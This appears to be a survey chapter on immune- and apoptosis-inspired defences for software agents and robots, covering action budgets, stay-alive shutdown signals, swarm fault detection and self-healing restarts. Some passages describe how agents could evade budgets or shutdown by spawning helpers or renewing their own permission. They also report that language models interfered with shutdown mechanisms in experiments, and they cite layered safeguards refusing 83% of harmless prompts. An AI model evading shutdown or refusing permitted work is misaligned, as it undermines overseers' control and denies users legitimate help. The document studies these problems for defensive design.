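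Even a short delay can be dangerous in a moving robot, which is why the Sandia team left out pH's delays. Somayaji also excluded systems with strict deadlines from his claim that computers can spare time. A robot moving at one metre per second travels an extra 64 centimetres if its stop command arrives 0.64 seconds late. A safer design might limit how often the robot accepts new tasks or messages from other robots, without slowing its steering or braking. This design would still need testing, since some messages are warnings to stop.

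Delays are weakest against an attack that needs only one action. A program that deletes a database or publishes a password does the same damage if it is delayed by a second. The delay is useful only if someone checks the action in the meantime. Somayaji and Forrest suggested using the time to analyse the suspect program more slowly and thoroughly. The protection then depends on the quality of the check, and the delay has to last until the check is finished.

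### Action budgets for language-model agents

The virus throttle works because harmful activity is much faster than normal activity. Ordinary users often contact no more than one new machine a second, while the Nimda worm tried to contact over a hundred. An agent that runs on a language model may act at the same speed whether it is carrying out its user's request or an attacker's instructions, because it can take several seconds to choose each action. A speed limit that stops the attack would then probably stop the user's work as well.

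An action budget limits the total instead. It allows an agent a fixed number of actions of a certain kind, such as sending emails or deleting files, before a person has to approve more. If an agent may take $k_i$ actions of type $i$ without approval, and the worst that one such action can do is $h_i$, then the most harm it can do within its budget is

$$H_{\max} = \sum_i k_i h_i$$

This limit holds even if no detector flags a problem, as long as the agent cannot bypass the counter and the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. It is useful only if the designer can cap each $h_i$. A budget of 20 payments gives little protection if one payment can empty the account, but if each payment is capped at $50, the total loss cannot exceed $1,000. For an irreversible action, the sensible budget may be zero, so that the agent needs approval every time.

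Agents can also get around a budget by dividing the work. If an agent can start ten helpers and each receives a fresh allowance, the real limit is eleven times the intended one. The lpr attack exploited a similar weakness in pH, which counted recent anomalies separately for each run of a program, so the attack registered as a thousand small offences instead of one large one. A single budget for each user or task, shared by all the helpers, would prevent this, but one faulty helper could use up the whole allowance and leave the others waiting for approval.

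## Shutdown as the default state

A throttle or an action budget limits an agent but leaves it running. An operator who wants the agent to stop completely can send a stop command, or can make stopping the default, so that the agent shuts itself down unless it keeps receiving permission to continue.

In *Apoptotic Robotics* (2011), Sterritt calls shutdown by default "strong" apoptotic computing and shutdown on command "weak". Both are forms of programmed shutdown, but Sterritt thinks only the strong form should have the biological name, because apoptosis, as he describes it, happens when "stay alive" signals stop. If ending on command were enough, then garbage collection, the routine many programming languages use to clear away data a program no longer needs, would count too.

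A stay-alive signal can also stop an agent that works correctly but is out of date. In their 2004 workshop paper *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, Sterritt and Hinchey take an example from Greenberg and colleagues. A university retired a server called omega.univ.edu and moved its work to other machines. A few years later, someone gave a new computer the old name, and it began receiving email that had been waiting on internet relays, much of it three years old. A mobile agent, a program that travels from computer to computer, could arrive just as late with valid credentials and might install a long-outdated upgrade that brought down the network. A permission that had expired in the meantime would prevent this, even though a detector would find no fault in the agent.

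### Heartbeats, permission and sleep

Engineers already used regular signals to monitor programs, and it is easy to confuse these with stay-alive signals.

| Signal | Sender | Meaning | If the signal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The agent | "I am alive" | The monitor assumes that the agent has failed |
| Pulse | The agent | "I am healthy" or "I am unhealthy" | As for a heartbeat, but the monitor may have had an earlier warning |
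| Stay-alive | A supervisor | "You may continue" | The agent shuts itself down |

The difference matters most when communication fails. An agent with a broken transmitter can no longer send its heartbeat but may carry on working unobserved, whereas an agent with a broken receiver gets no stay-alive signals and shuts down.

NASA's Deep Space 1 probe is a precedent for the pulse. It reported its condition by sending one of a few tones, ranging from nominal to urgent, instead of a full stream of measurements. This reduced the amount of data sent to Earth, but operators lost their feel for how the craft was performing, so engineers had to add summaries of its data. A supervisor that relied on a pulse alone to decide whether to renew an agent's permission would have equally little information.

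In *Biologically-Inspired Concepts for Autonomic Self-Protection in Multiagent Systems*, Sterritt and Hinchey add a milder measure called quiescence, a sleep state from which an agent can return. The name comes from cells that have left the cycle of growth and division. Most nerve cells never re-enter the cycle, but some other cells do when the body needs more of them. The agent with the outdated upgrade could go to sleep just before installing it and wait for confirmation. It would then resume its work or destroy itself, depending on the answer.

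A patent application by Sterritt and Hinchey (2013), *Autonomic and Apoptopic Systems in Computing, Robotics, and Security*, combines sleep with self-destruction. One device tells another to deactivate, and the sleeping device destroys itself if no stay-alive signal arrives within a set period. Because the countdown starts only after the sleep instruction arrives, an attacker can keep the device running by blocking that instruction, as with any stop command. Other claims in the application avoid this problem by having a coordinator send regular "stay-awake" signals. A device that stops receiving them destroys itself after the set period.

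### From lost programs to spacecraft

The idea of a permission that runs out is older than Sterritt's project, which began in 2002. In *A protocol for orphan detection and termination in mobile agent systems* (1997), Baumann addressed orphans, programs that keep running after whatever they were working for has gone. He gave each mobile agent a limited amount of "energy", which it uses up to obtain resources. He called this passive termination, as distinct from active termination, which requires someone to find the agent first.

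Other researchers used the word apoptosis for designs that wait for a trigger. Tschudin proposed it for large distributed systems, where "a termination signal will propagate" after some external event (quoted in Sterritt). Riordan and Alessandri wanted to protect computers after someone publishes a weakness in a program but before administrators have fixed it. They proposed an "apoptosis service provider" that holds a secret for each program. When a weakness is published, the provider releases that program's secret, and computers respond as their owners have chosen, such as by shutting the program down or warning someone.

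Both proposals are weak in Sterritt's sense. A computer that is cut off from the network when the provider releases the secret will keep running the vulnerable program. If the secret leaked early, anyone who had it could shut down the program on every computer set to respond to it.

Sterritt and Hinchey developed the strong version for a mission NASA was considering, the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm. A stationary factory ship would assemble and release 1,000 very small spacecraft to explore the asteroid belt. The planners assumed 60% to 70% of them would be lost on entering the belt. The survivors would form groups with three roles. Workers would each carry one scientific instrument, rulers would direct the workers, and messengers would handle communication within the swarm and with Earth.

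Each ruler would send stay-alive signals to its workers. It would stop sending them to a worker that malfunctioned and could not repair itself, or that an asteroid or a solar storm had damaged. Another worker could then take over the lost worker's task. *Engineering Ultimate Self-Protection in Autonomic Agents for Space Exploration Missions*, by Sterritt and Hinchey, also proposes that rulers stop sending the signal to craft whose batteries no longer recharge properly, a problem the two expected after several months.

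The signals have to come from nearby, because a message to mission control and back can take 40 minutes or more. But if an asteroid destroys a ruler, all of its workers, even healthy ones, stop receiving signals at once. The plan is to promote a worker to replace a lost ruler, which the swarm would have to do before the workers' permission ran out.

Sterritt and Hinchey treat the swarm as a trusted private environment, which removes most of the security problems that an agent on the internet would face. In 2004 they said that, for agents in general, they could put the idea forward only as a concept because there was no agreed standard.

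Little of this was ever built, so the case for strong shutdown rests almost entirely on argument. *Achieving Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Autonomic and Apoptotic Computing* (Sterritt, 2020) still describes the swarm as a concept mission. It reports 16 patents from the work with NASA, but a patent doesn't require evidence that a mechanism makes anything safer. It also reports later research on a "killswitch" intended to stop small satellites called CubeSats from adding to space debris. A master's dissertation by Jones implemented stay-alive signals in software, but its purpose was to compare the memory requirements of two programming approaches.

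### Why a stop command may not be enough

Sterritt argues that only a built-in default can guarantee safety, because a stop command may never arrive or may have no effect. He imagines an agent that carries password updates and ends up on a hostile computer. Whoever controls that computer can block the stop command, but blocking a stay-alive signal would only hasten the agent's destruction. He also suggests that a robot able to adapt its behaviour might learn to ignore a stop command.

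Shutdown by default is more useful when communication fails systematically than when messages are lost at random, for instance when an attacker controls the connection, a cable has been cut, or nobody knows where the agent is. Operators can largely overcome random loss by repeating the stop command. If a network loses 1% of messages at random, an operator who sends the command three times has only a one in a million chance of failing to deliver it.

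The obvious objection is that an attacker can now kill agents just by blocking their signals. Which design is safer depends on what the attacker can do:

| Attacker's ability | With a stop command | With stay-alive signals |
|---|---|---|
| Block messages | The agent keeps running when it should stop | The agent stops when it should keep running |
| Forge messages | The agent stops when it should keep running | The agent keeps running when it should stop |

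Digital signatures make signals difficult to forge, provided that each signal also carries a time or serial number to prevent an attacker from replaying an old one. Blocking signals is often much easier, since it may take only a radio jammer or a flood of traffic. When signatures are good, blocking is therefore the main threat, and it can keep a bad agent running if the system relies on a stop command or shut down a good one if it relies on stay-alive signals.

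Neither stopping nor continuing to run is always less harmful. An agent that can transfer money should probably stop when it loses contact, but an alarm should keep running. Sterritt describes a care home where, for fire safety, the outer doors could not be locked from the inside and had alarms instead. One alarm developed a fault that nobody noticed, and a resident with dementia walked out without warm clothes but was found quickly. An alarm that shut itself down on losing its permission would leave the door just as unprotected. Sterritt's group had a mobile robot watch the door with ultrasonic sensors until a technician could come, which suggests that protective equipment should not stop until its replacement is in place.

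Cutting a drone's power in flight is not a safe default, so its designer would have to define shutdown as landing or returning to base. Both require much of the machine to keep working.

### How many missed signals to allow

An agent that shuts down after a single missed signal would stop constantly on an ordinary network. Allowing several misses prevents this, but it also gives a dangerous agent more time. Let $N$ be the number of agents, $T$ the number of seconds between signals, $p$ the chance that a signal is lost, and $k$ the number of misses in a row that causes a shutdown. If losses are independent, then approximately

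$$\text{false shutdowns per day} = N \times \frac{86{,}400}{T} \times p^{k}, \qquad \text{longest delay} = kT \text{ seconds}$$

Take 1,000 agents that should each receive a signal every 10 seconds, with 1% of signals lost. Each agent is due 8,640 signals a day. With shutdown after three misses, the formula gives 1,000 × 8,640 × 0.01³, or 8.64 false shutdowns a day. It counts a run of four misses twice, and correcting for this gives 8.55. (The calculation assumes that operators restart the agents promptly.)

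| Shutdown after | False shutdowns among 1,000 agents | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 misses | About 855 a day | 20 seconds |
| 3 misses | 8 or 9 a day | 30 seconds |
| 4 misses | One every 12 days | 40 seconds |
| 5 misses | One every 3 years | 50 seconds |

Waiting for five misses looks well worth the 20 extra seconds of delay, since it makes false shutdowns 10,000 times rarer. Sending signals more often looks better still. With a signal every 5 seconds and shutdown after six misses, the delay is again 30 seconds, but a false shutdown would happen only about once in 160 years.

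These figures assume that losses are independent, but real losses often aren't. Suppose instead that each agent's connection fails completely for one minute in every 100. The average loss is still 1%, but each failure now removes six signals in a row, enough to shut the agent down at any setting in the table. The 1,000 agents would have 14,400 false shutdowns a day instead of eight or nine. Sending signals more often would not help, because every signal sent during that minute would be lost.

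In the extreme case, an attacker jams every signal for 30 seconds, which stops all 1,000 agents at the three-miss setting. Raising the limit to five nearly eliminated false shutdowns under random loss, but it only forces the attacker to jam for another 20 seconds. If the attacker blocks only half the signals, at random, an agent still shuts down after an average of 140 seconds with a limit of three misses, or a little over ten minutes with a limit of five. A crash of the computer that sends the signals has the same effect as complete jamming.

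Quiescence makes these mistakes much less harmful. Suppose an agent goes to sleep after three missed signals, wakes at the next valid one, and destroys itself only after an hour of silence. Under random loss, eight or nine agents a day would fall asleep by mistake, usually for about 10 seconds. With the one-minute failures, each agent would sleep for about 40 seconds in every 100 minutes. A jammer could still put the whole group to sleep but would have to keep jamming for an hour to destroy it. However, an agent that sleeps on a hostile computer for an hour leaves its passwords there all that time. Sterritt's own example therefore needs a short countdown to destruction, which makes the risk of losing good agents to a jammer much higher.

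Operators can also use a stop command alongside the default. When the network is working, the command stops most agents at once. The default can therefore allow more misses, because it has to stop only the agents that the command failed to reach.

### HADES and the obedient tumour

The most detailed test of self-destructing agents is a simulation of a system called HADES, for "Healing and Agent Death Encouraging Stability". In *A Multi-Agent System that Attains Longevity via Death*, Olsen and Siegelmann (2007) used it to study whether a population of agents could survive when some members began to multiply out of control, much as tumour cells do.

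The agents occupy a three-dimensional grid with 32,000 positions. Healthy agents keep the space around them empty, which limits them to about 4,000. Each agent has four internal routines. One creates new agents, another suppresses this when it senses damage, a third repairs damage, and the fourth shuts the agent down. A damaged agent first tries to repair itself and dies if it keeps failing. At each step, a healthy agent has a 0.24% chance of dying from other causes, such as age, and a 0.25% chance of creating a new agent if there is room.

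Very rarely, damage disables all four routines in a particular order, beginning with repair. The agent then becomes irregular. It copies itself regardless of how much space there is and passes the damage on to its copies. The growing cluster pushes healthy agents together until they have no room to reproduce.

A healthy agent whose space has been invaded sends a "Please Die" signal to its immediate surroundings, and any agent that dies sends an "I Died" signal, which is twice as strong. An agent shuts itself down once it has received a certain number of these signals. Because irregular agents crowd together, each "I Died" signal reaches many of them but few of the widely spaced healthy agents.

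"Please Die" was not enough on its own. Irregular agents grew to about 30,000, and fewer than 400 healthy ones remained. With both signals, the outcome after 1,000 steps depended on how many signals an agent needed before it died and on how early the signalling began:

| Setting | Healthy agents | Irregular agents | Irregular share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signals of either kind | 2,996 | 89 | 2.9% |
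| Two signals of the same kind | 2,588 | 105 | 3.9% |
| Three signals of the same kind | 2,187 | 170 | 7.2% |
| Two signals, starting once there are 1,000 irregular agents | 2,021 | 224 | 10.0% |
| Ten signals of the same kind | 18 | 720 | 97.6% |
| Two signals, starting once there are 10,000 irregular agents | 15 | 656 | 97.8% |

Acting early and on little evidence worked best, even though healthy agents can receive the same signals and die. In runs where the response started late, the signals killed most of the irregular agents, but by then hardly any healthy ones were left. Even with the best setting, some irregular agents survived, and the healthy population ended at about three quarters of its normal size. Olsen and Siegelmann attribute the shortfall to random deaths, slow replacement and the agents' need for space.

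In a 2008 extension, Olsen, Siegelmann-Danieli and Siegelmann tried various impairments and described runaway multiplication as the most difficult. As before, agents repaired themselves if they could and killed themselves if they couldn't, and their neighbours produced healthy replacements.

HADES is a weak design in Sterritt's terms, because agents die when others tell them to. The results also depend on the generous assumption that an irregular agent, which has lost its own shutdown routine and ignores every other goal, still counts the death signals it receives and obeys them. It also sends only one signal, when it dies, so it cannot flood healthy neighbours with requests to die. A malicious agent would have no reason to accept either restriction. *Multi-Agent System that Attains Longevity via Death*, a conference paper by Olsen and Siegelmann, describes the system in its abstract as robust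 to "failures and attacks", but the simulation supports this only for failures after which agents still obey death signals.

If even one irregular agent ignored the signals, its copies would presumably inherit the defect. The signals would then kill the irregular agents that still responded, leaving more room for the defective copies to multiply. Any population that copies itself with errors has this problem, which raises the question of when self-destruction can survive natural selection.

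### When self-destruction benefits a lineage

Standard evolutionary theory holds that natural selection can't favour programmed death, at least where the benefit goes only to others. An animal that lives longer has more chances to reproduce, so a gene for dying early should disappear. In *Programed Death is Favored by Natural Selection in Spatial Systems*, Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015) argue that this reasoning leaves out the effect of where organisms live.

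Their model is a flat grid. Each position is empty, holds a resource such as prey, or holds a resource with a consumer living on it. Resources spread into neighbouring empty positions. At each step, a consumer has a chance $p$ of reproducing into each neighbouring position that holds an unused resource. It has a chance $v$ of exhausting its own position, which leaves the position empty. It also has a chance $q$ of dying from an inherited programme, which leaves the resource behind for others. If the population is thoroughly mixed, the strain with the lowest value of

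$$\frac{v+q}{p}$$

drives the others extinct. Programmed death only increases this value, so the winning strain has $q = 0$ and never dies of its own accord.

On the grid, the result reverses. Consumers without programmed death use up the resources around them, and their descendants, who live nearby, are left short. Consumers that die early leave resources that their own relatives are likely to use. Mortal invaders sometimes took over a population of immortals, but in several million trials no immortal invader took over a mortal population. However, longer-lived strains could be ahead for hundreds of generations before they lost.

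The result held in many variations of the model, including some with sexual reproduction and limited migration. It failed when offspring could travel far enough to mix the population, or when resources were unlimited. Where it held, the best lifespan depended on how fast resources grew compared with how fast consumers exhausted them. Werfel and colleagues fitted a curve to their results, which predicts that consumers evolve to live about 4 steps on average when the two rates are equal, and about 48 when resources grow ten times as fast. *Altruistic Aging* reports a similar limit from a different model, in which shorter-lived groups on separate islands can beat ageless ones only if migration between the islands is slow enough.

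In software, conditions favour programmed shutdown when copies belong to one owner and share a limited pool of memory or processing time. When one copy shuts down, the others get what it was using. On an open network, the freed capacity may go to a competitor's agents, as in the well-mixed population where programmed death loses. The model's slow dynamics also suggest that an owner who removed the mechanism might benefit for a long time before any shared harm appeared.

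The comparison is limited because every consumer in the model is healthy and dies at random, which resembles an expiry date more than the removal of a faulty agent. The model also leaves out human owners' ability to look ahead, sign contracts and punish cheating. An operator who controls every copy can impose shutdown regardless of what selection would favour, provided the agents cannot change the shutdown mechanism.

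### An agent that renews its own permission

A maintenance agent might keep a company's servers running while relying on a program on one of them for its stay-alive signals. To stop the agent, an operator switches off that program. The agent detects a failed service and restarts it, as it would any other, and so renews its own permission to run. The shutdown default has then failed to protect anyone, even though nothing malicious has happened.

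The same example shows a gap in Sterritt's argument. A robot that can learn to ignore a stop command can also learn to ignore the absence of permission, if it can change the software that checks for permission. Shutdown by default helps when a command is lost or blocked, but protection against an agent that disobeys has to come from a switch the agent cannot control, such as the separate hardware with its own power supply that Avizienis proposed. Sterritt partly recognises this. He warns that a system's self-monitoring may fail, or that the system may "deny" being unhealthy, and concludes that the trigger must lie outside the "self".

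Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that some language models interfere with shutdown mechanisms they can access.

One practical way to prevent a software agent from overriding its own shutdown is to let the services it uses control its permissions. The agent gets credentials that expire after a few minutes, and the email server or bank refuses any request without valid ones. Once these expire, the agent may keep running, but it can no longer send email or move money through those services. This fails if the agent can issue itself credentials or create a second agent with a fresh set. It also doesn't stop work the agent has already scheduled, such as a payment due next week, unless the services check again when the payment is due.

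An agent can also renew its permission indirectly, by influencing whoever grants it. In NASA's swarm, a ruler that relied only on workers' reports of their health would keep renewing permission for a faulty worker that reported itself healthy. Two agents that send each other stay-alive signals could keep each other running indefinitely. The supervisor needs evidence that the agent does not produce, and the supervisor's own permission has to come from a source other than that agent.

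Permission to keep running ultimately has to come from a person. But 1,000 agents that each need a signal every 10 seconds need 100 signals a second, and nobody can personally approve that many, so a program has to send them. If that program's authority never expires, it will keep renewing agents long after everyone has forgotten them, like the relays that held the university's old email. A person could instead renew the program's authority once a day. Forgotten agents would then stop within about a day, but so would useful ones whose operator was off sick and had no deputy.

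## Keeping a defence from harming what it protects

A shutdown rule that stops a useful agent because its operator is off sick harms the system it exists to protect. The body limits this kind of harm through tolerance, which prevents responses to harmless things, and suppression, which restrains a response that has already started. A defence needs both, because even a justified response can go on too long. The two overlap in the body, where some immune cells create tolerance by suppressing others.

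### How the body tolerates what is common

The thymus produces some tolerance in advance, by removing lymphocytes that bind to the body's own molecules. The cross-regulation model, developed by Jorge Carneiro and other researchers, describes a kind of tolerance that the body maintains continuously. It involves three types of cell:

- Antigen-presenting cells display fragments of material, called antigens, on their surface. In the version that engineers borrowed, each one has room for three T-cells.
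- Effector cells are T-cells that can start an attack.
- Regulatory cells are T-cells that stop effector cells from multiplying.

An effector cell multiplies only if no regulatory cell shares its presenting cell. Regulatory cells depend on the effector cells they restrain, because a regulatory cell multiplies only if it shares its presenting cell with at least one effector cell.

Whether the body attacks an antigen depends on how many presenting cells display it. If few do, effector cells always take over and the body attacks. If many do, regulatory cells take over if there are enough of them at the start, and otherwise effector cells do. The body therefore tolerates abundant and persistent material, such as its own tissue, without needing a list of what belongs to it.

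### Robots that tolerate common behaviour

Tarapore, Christensen and colleagues (2013), in *Abnormality Detection in Multiagent Systems Inspired by the Adaptive Immune System*, used this model to find faulty members of a swarm. They treated each agent's behaviour as an antigen. At every time step, each of 20 simulated agents did the following:

1. It described its own recent behaviour with six yes-or-no answers, such as whether it had usually had close neighbours and whether it was moving. This gives 64 possible patterns.
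2. It counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours showed each pattern.
3. It ran its own copy of the cross-regulation model, in which more neighbours with a pattern meant more presenting cells for it.
4. It exchanged half of its simulated T-cells with a neighbour.
5. It compared the regulatory and effector cells that recognised each pattern, and tolerated the pattern if the regulatory cells outnumbered the effector cells.

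The comparison in the last step also includes cells that recognise similar patterns, but gives them less weight. If $H_{ij}$ is the number of answers that differ between the pattern that cell type $i$ recognises and pattern $j$, the agent tolerates pattern $j$ when

$$\sum_i \theta_{ij} R_i > \sum_i \theta_{ij} E_i, \qquad \theta_{ij} = e^{-H_{ij}/0.15}$$

where $R_i$ and $E_i$ are the amounts of regulatory and effector cells of type $i$. One different answer reduces a cell's weight to about 0.13%, so nearly all the weight goes to exact matches. The swarm classified an agent as abnormal if most of its ten neighbours did not tolerate its pattern.

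The first test had 20 agents, none of them faulty. They all gathered together, dispersed, flocked or followed a moving target, with 20 runs of each behaviour. In 79 of the 80 runs, the agents tolerated one another more than 97% of the time on average. In the other run, 18 agents formed one cluster and two formed another. The 18 classified the two as abnormal, although neither had a fault, because the method detects only unusual behaviour.

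Next, one agent moved in a straight line, wandered at random, circled or stopped while the other 19 behaved normally. In 14 of the 16 combinations of normal and faulty behaviour, the swarm detected the faulty agent more than half the time in a typical run. One of the two exceptions was a faulty agent moving in a straight line while the others flocked. Healthy agents often flocked with it, so its behaviour was no longer unusual.

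Tolerance was clearest when agents changed their behaviour. All 20 continued to tolerate one another after switching together from gathering to dispersing halfway through a run. When only one switched, the others classified it as abnormal more than half the time in a typical run. The swarm therefore classified the same behaviour differently depending on how many agents shared it. A detector with a fixed description of normal behaviour would have needed a new one when all 20 switched.

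### Tests with noisy sensors and real robots

Those agents were points in an abstract space with perfect information about their neighbours. *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) moved the method to a physics simulation of 20 e-puck robots with noisy, short-range sensors. To make up for the noise, neighbouring robots voted on what they had observed. Each robot then collected the model's classifications for nine seconds, after which the swarm spent one second voting on which robots were abnormal.

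Each run lasted ten minutes and had one faulty robot. The team tested seven faults with five normal behaviours. In the four simpler behaviours, the swarm recognised five of the faults, including stopped wheels and obstructed proximity sensors, 89% of the time on average. It recognised a robot whose front proximity sensors always read zero 55% of the time, and one with false readings of its neighbours' distance and direction 32% of the time.

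In the fifth task, foraging, robots searched for a resource and carried it back to a nest. The swarm detected false readings from the distance and direction sensor only 1% of the time, because robots spent 92% of their time searching or returning and did not use the sensor for either. It is reasonable to tolerate a robot whose broken sensor makes no difference, but the fault could matter as soon as the task changes.

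When all the robots were healthy, the swarm correctly tolerated them 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. At 98%, a swarm voting on each of its 20 robots every ten seconds would reach 144 wrong verdicts an hour. Many would concern the same few robots, such as ones that took up to two minutes to find the flock. Even so, a swarm that isolated a robot after a single verdict against it could soon lose healthy members.

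Collecting verdicts for longer reduced false alarms but delayed detection. Tarapore and colleagues recommend a long collection period when dealing with a suspected fault is expensive, and a short one when a faulty robot could cause a catastrophe.

Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019), in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, also tested the method on seven real mobile robots doing three common swarm tasks, with several kinds of sensor and motor fault. They report that the robots reliably detected one another's faults, even when the swarm changed its behaviour during operation.

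### When most of the swarm is faulty

A method that tolerates common behaviour should fail when a fault is common. The 2013 and 2017 simulations did not test this, because they never had more than one faulty agent at a time. But Tarapore and colleagues describe their method as roughly a majority rule, so it would probably tolerate a fault that most agents shared.

Suppose a bad software update stops the left wheel of 15 out of 20 robots, which makes them drive in circles. If the robots are well mixed, a healthy robot will have an average of 7.9 circling robots among its ten nearest neighbours, and a circling robot will have 7.4. Because circling is now the most common behaviour, the swarm would tolerate it and classify the five healthy robots as abnormal. If it then isolated those five, it would remove every working robot.

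A fault may escape detection even when only a minority of agents share it. In one of the 2013 runs in which all the agents switched to dispersing, a quarter of them still showed the pattern typical of gathering. The agents generally went on tolerating one another after such switches, so a fault shared by five robots out of 20 might also be tolerated. An attacker could exploit this by compromising many agents at once instead of one at a time.

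Tarapore and colleagues suggested in 2013 that agents flagged as abnormal could undergo a test designed for their task. In the example, this would clear the five healthy robots but miss the 15 faulty ones, because the swarm had not flagged them.

When most of the robots are faulty, comparing them with one another cannot show which ones are at fault. In 2017 the team proposed that each robot compare its own record of its behaviour with what its neighbours report. A robot whose own record shows it driving straight could then detect that it is circling, no matter how many others are circling too.

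Another possibility is to judge each robot against a fixed standard. *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* simulates up to 20 robots, all with motors and sensors that gradually wear out. It assesses whether an immune-inspired detector catches robots that have fallen below a defined level of performance and tolerates those above it. However, someone has to choose that level and revise it when the task changes, and learning from the swarm was supposed to avoid that work.

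### A defence that restarts what it protects

Suppression matters most when the response is disruptive. TNO's self-healing software responds by restarting the application under attack, so every response interrupts the service it protects.

Kubernetes regularly sends each application a short request, called a liveness probe, and restarts the application's container if it gets no answer. TNO's software adds a small companion program, called a lymphocyte, that intercepts these probes. When the lymphocyte classifies the application as infected, it does not answer the probe, and Kubernetes replaces the container with a clean copy.

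In Gijsen and colleagues' experiment, the lymphocyte's only rule was to trigger a restart after detecting both an attempt to break in or steal credentials and the execution of malicious code. This provides some tolerance, because a user who repeatedly mistypes a password will not cause a restart.

The two attack scenarios, each run ten times, differed only in the second step:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
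|---|---|---|
| First step | Guessing passwords by brute force | Guessing passwords by brute force |
| Second step | Hiding database commands in the application's input | Hiding operating-system commands in the application's input |
| Average detection time | 3.2 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Average restart time | 9.1 seconds | 9.6 seconds |

Most of the detection time came from the settings of the monitoring tools. One tool read the application's log every second and another grouped alerts every five seconds, which added an average delay of (1 + 5)/2 = 3 seconds.

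Each attack therefore interrupted clean service for about 13 seconds, and the defence itself caused more than nine of those seconds. If someone attacked a single copy of the application once a minute, restarts would keep it offline about 16% of the time. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service could trigger restarts on purpose.

The team planned for four copies so that the others could carry the load during a restart. The results for this setup come from a mathematical model, which assumes a ten-second restart and covers different speeds of attack. In the fastest case, an attacker needs about a minute to compromise a copy, and the infection then spreads to another copy within 15 seconds. The defence has to check every three seconds to keep an average of three copies running and uninfected. If the first compromise takes ten minutes instead, checking every 18 seconds is enough.

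A rough calculation shows how much of the difficulty comes from spreading. If copies could not infect one another, each would be clean for an average of 60 seconds, infected for $s$ seconds until the defence noticed, and offline for ten. The share of time that it is running and uninfected would be

$$\frac{60}{60+s+10}$$

This stays at or above 75% if $s$ is at most ten seconds. Spreading between copies cuts the time available to three seconds, so separating the copies better might help more than checking them more often.

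Gijsen and colleagues imagined an attacker who uses a language model to rewrite scripts that fail. They tested with hand-written scripts that could not adapt this way, so they did not measure how the software would cope with an attacker who changes tactics. They also did not upload the crypto-mining program that the attack was supposed to install.

### The suppression dilemma

The lymphocyte raises its threat level when it detects an attack technique. If the level never fell, old alarms would accumulate until the software overreacted to minor events. The version in the experiment therefore lowered the level after 60 seconds and ignored any repetition of the same technique during that time.

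Suppressing repeated alerts helps when one attack produces a burst of identical ones, but it also hides a real second attack. Suppose the lymphocyte detects an intruder and a clean copy is running ten seconds later. If the intruder immediately repeats the attack, the software will ignore it for most of the next minute. The team reports that its software still detected every attack step in its runs, but the suppression window distorted the detection times for repeated attacks, so the team published times only for the first.

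The model's listed settings include no such window, so its results are probably too optimistic. In the fastest case, a clean copy stays clean for a minute on average. The model assumes random (exponentially distributed) intervals, so about 57% ($1-e^{-50/60}$) of repeat attacks would come during the 50 seconds of suppression left after a restart, when the lymphocyte would not respond to them.

Kubernetes has its own form of suppression: it delays further restarts after the first five. Under repeated attack, this delay keeps a copy offline when a quick restart would have brought it back. Gijsen and colleagues mention that other researchers found the same behaviour in a commercial platform for industrial controllers.

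The two limits also affect each other. Gijsen and colleagues say that a shorter suppression window would be a simple way to stop the software from missing repeated attacks. But it would also make the defence reach the restart limit sooner. An intruder who attacked again as soon as each copy came back could use up five quick restarts in little more than a minute. With the 60-second window, this would take over four minutes, because the lymphocyte responds to the same technique at most once a minute.

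A more flexible method is the leaky bucket, a counter that rises with each alarm and falls steadily over time. The defence responds only when the counter passes a set level, so a rapid series of alarms triggers a response but occasional ones don't. Gijsen and colleagues warn that such methods may make the defence overreact or add a lot of complexity. They also doubt that replacing the fixed rules with a trained AI agent would solve the problem.

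They call this the suppression dilemma and do not expect a general solution, since the immune system still causes allergies and sometimes fails to respond after millions of years of evolution. They found stronger, practical evidence in discussions with other specialists, which turned up many cases that would each need slightly different suppression.

Suppression cannot end the attack, because the software wipes the malicious code but leaves the weakness that let it in. The cycle of attack and restart could continue until someone patched the application. Gijsen and colleagues also want a human supervisor to be able to switch the defence to "monitor and log only" at any moment, and to undo any changes it has made to its own settings. These controls would protect against a defence that had gone wrong, but a supervisor who switched to monitoring during a real attack would leave the application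 exposed.

### Measuring autoimmunity

Shen and colleagues propose testing each new defence, or "vaccine", for autoimmunity before using it in an agent that runs on a language model. A program called the Thymus Simulator generates examples of harmless behaviour and measures the vaccine's autoimmunity rate, the share of these examples that it blocks. The simulator rejects a vaccine if this rate reaches the ceiling of 1% to 5%, or if the vaccine makes the agent's reasoning noticeably less consistent with its goal. If an agent has several vaccines, their combined rate must stay below the same ceiling. This rule is sensible because vaccines that are acceptable individually could block far too much together.

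Shen and colleagues allow a vaccine to pass, block or quarantine an action, or raise an alert, but the rate counts only blocks. A vaccine could quarantine every harmless action and still have a rate of zero. The rate also gives every action the same weight, so blocking a routine web search counts as much as blocking a hospital's emergency message. A better measure would count every response that stops or delays a harmless action, weighted by the harm the interruption does.

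Even the proposed ceiling could be too high for long tasks. If a defence wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent has a 37% chance of completing a 100-action task without interruption. At 5%, the chance is 0.6%. A blocked agent may be able to try another route, but users would probably notice the interruptions and be tempted to turn the defence off.

To be 95% confident that a defence wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of harmless actions, a tester needs to see it allow about 300 of them in a row, and those actions have to resemble what the agent will do in practice. Shen and colleagues plan to keep adding examples from the agent's own history, which should help as long as that history does not contain an unnoticed attack.

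Large-scale experiments have not yet measured the rate itself. In the closest available result, Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack of safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts. Those prompts went to chat models and may be harder to classify than ordinary requests, but 83% is so far above the 5% ceiling that it would be unwise to assume a layered defence will stay within it.

### A worm that patched computers

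The best-known case of a defence that harmed what it protected is Welchia, a worm that appeared in August 2003. It entered computers through the same Windows flaw that another worm, Blaster, had begun exploiting about a week earlier. Welchia removed Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer, and then searched for more computers to treat.

Welchia searched for other computers by sending short messages to large numbers of network addresses and waiting for replies. So many infected computers did this at once that the traffic overwhelmed some networks.

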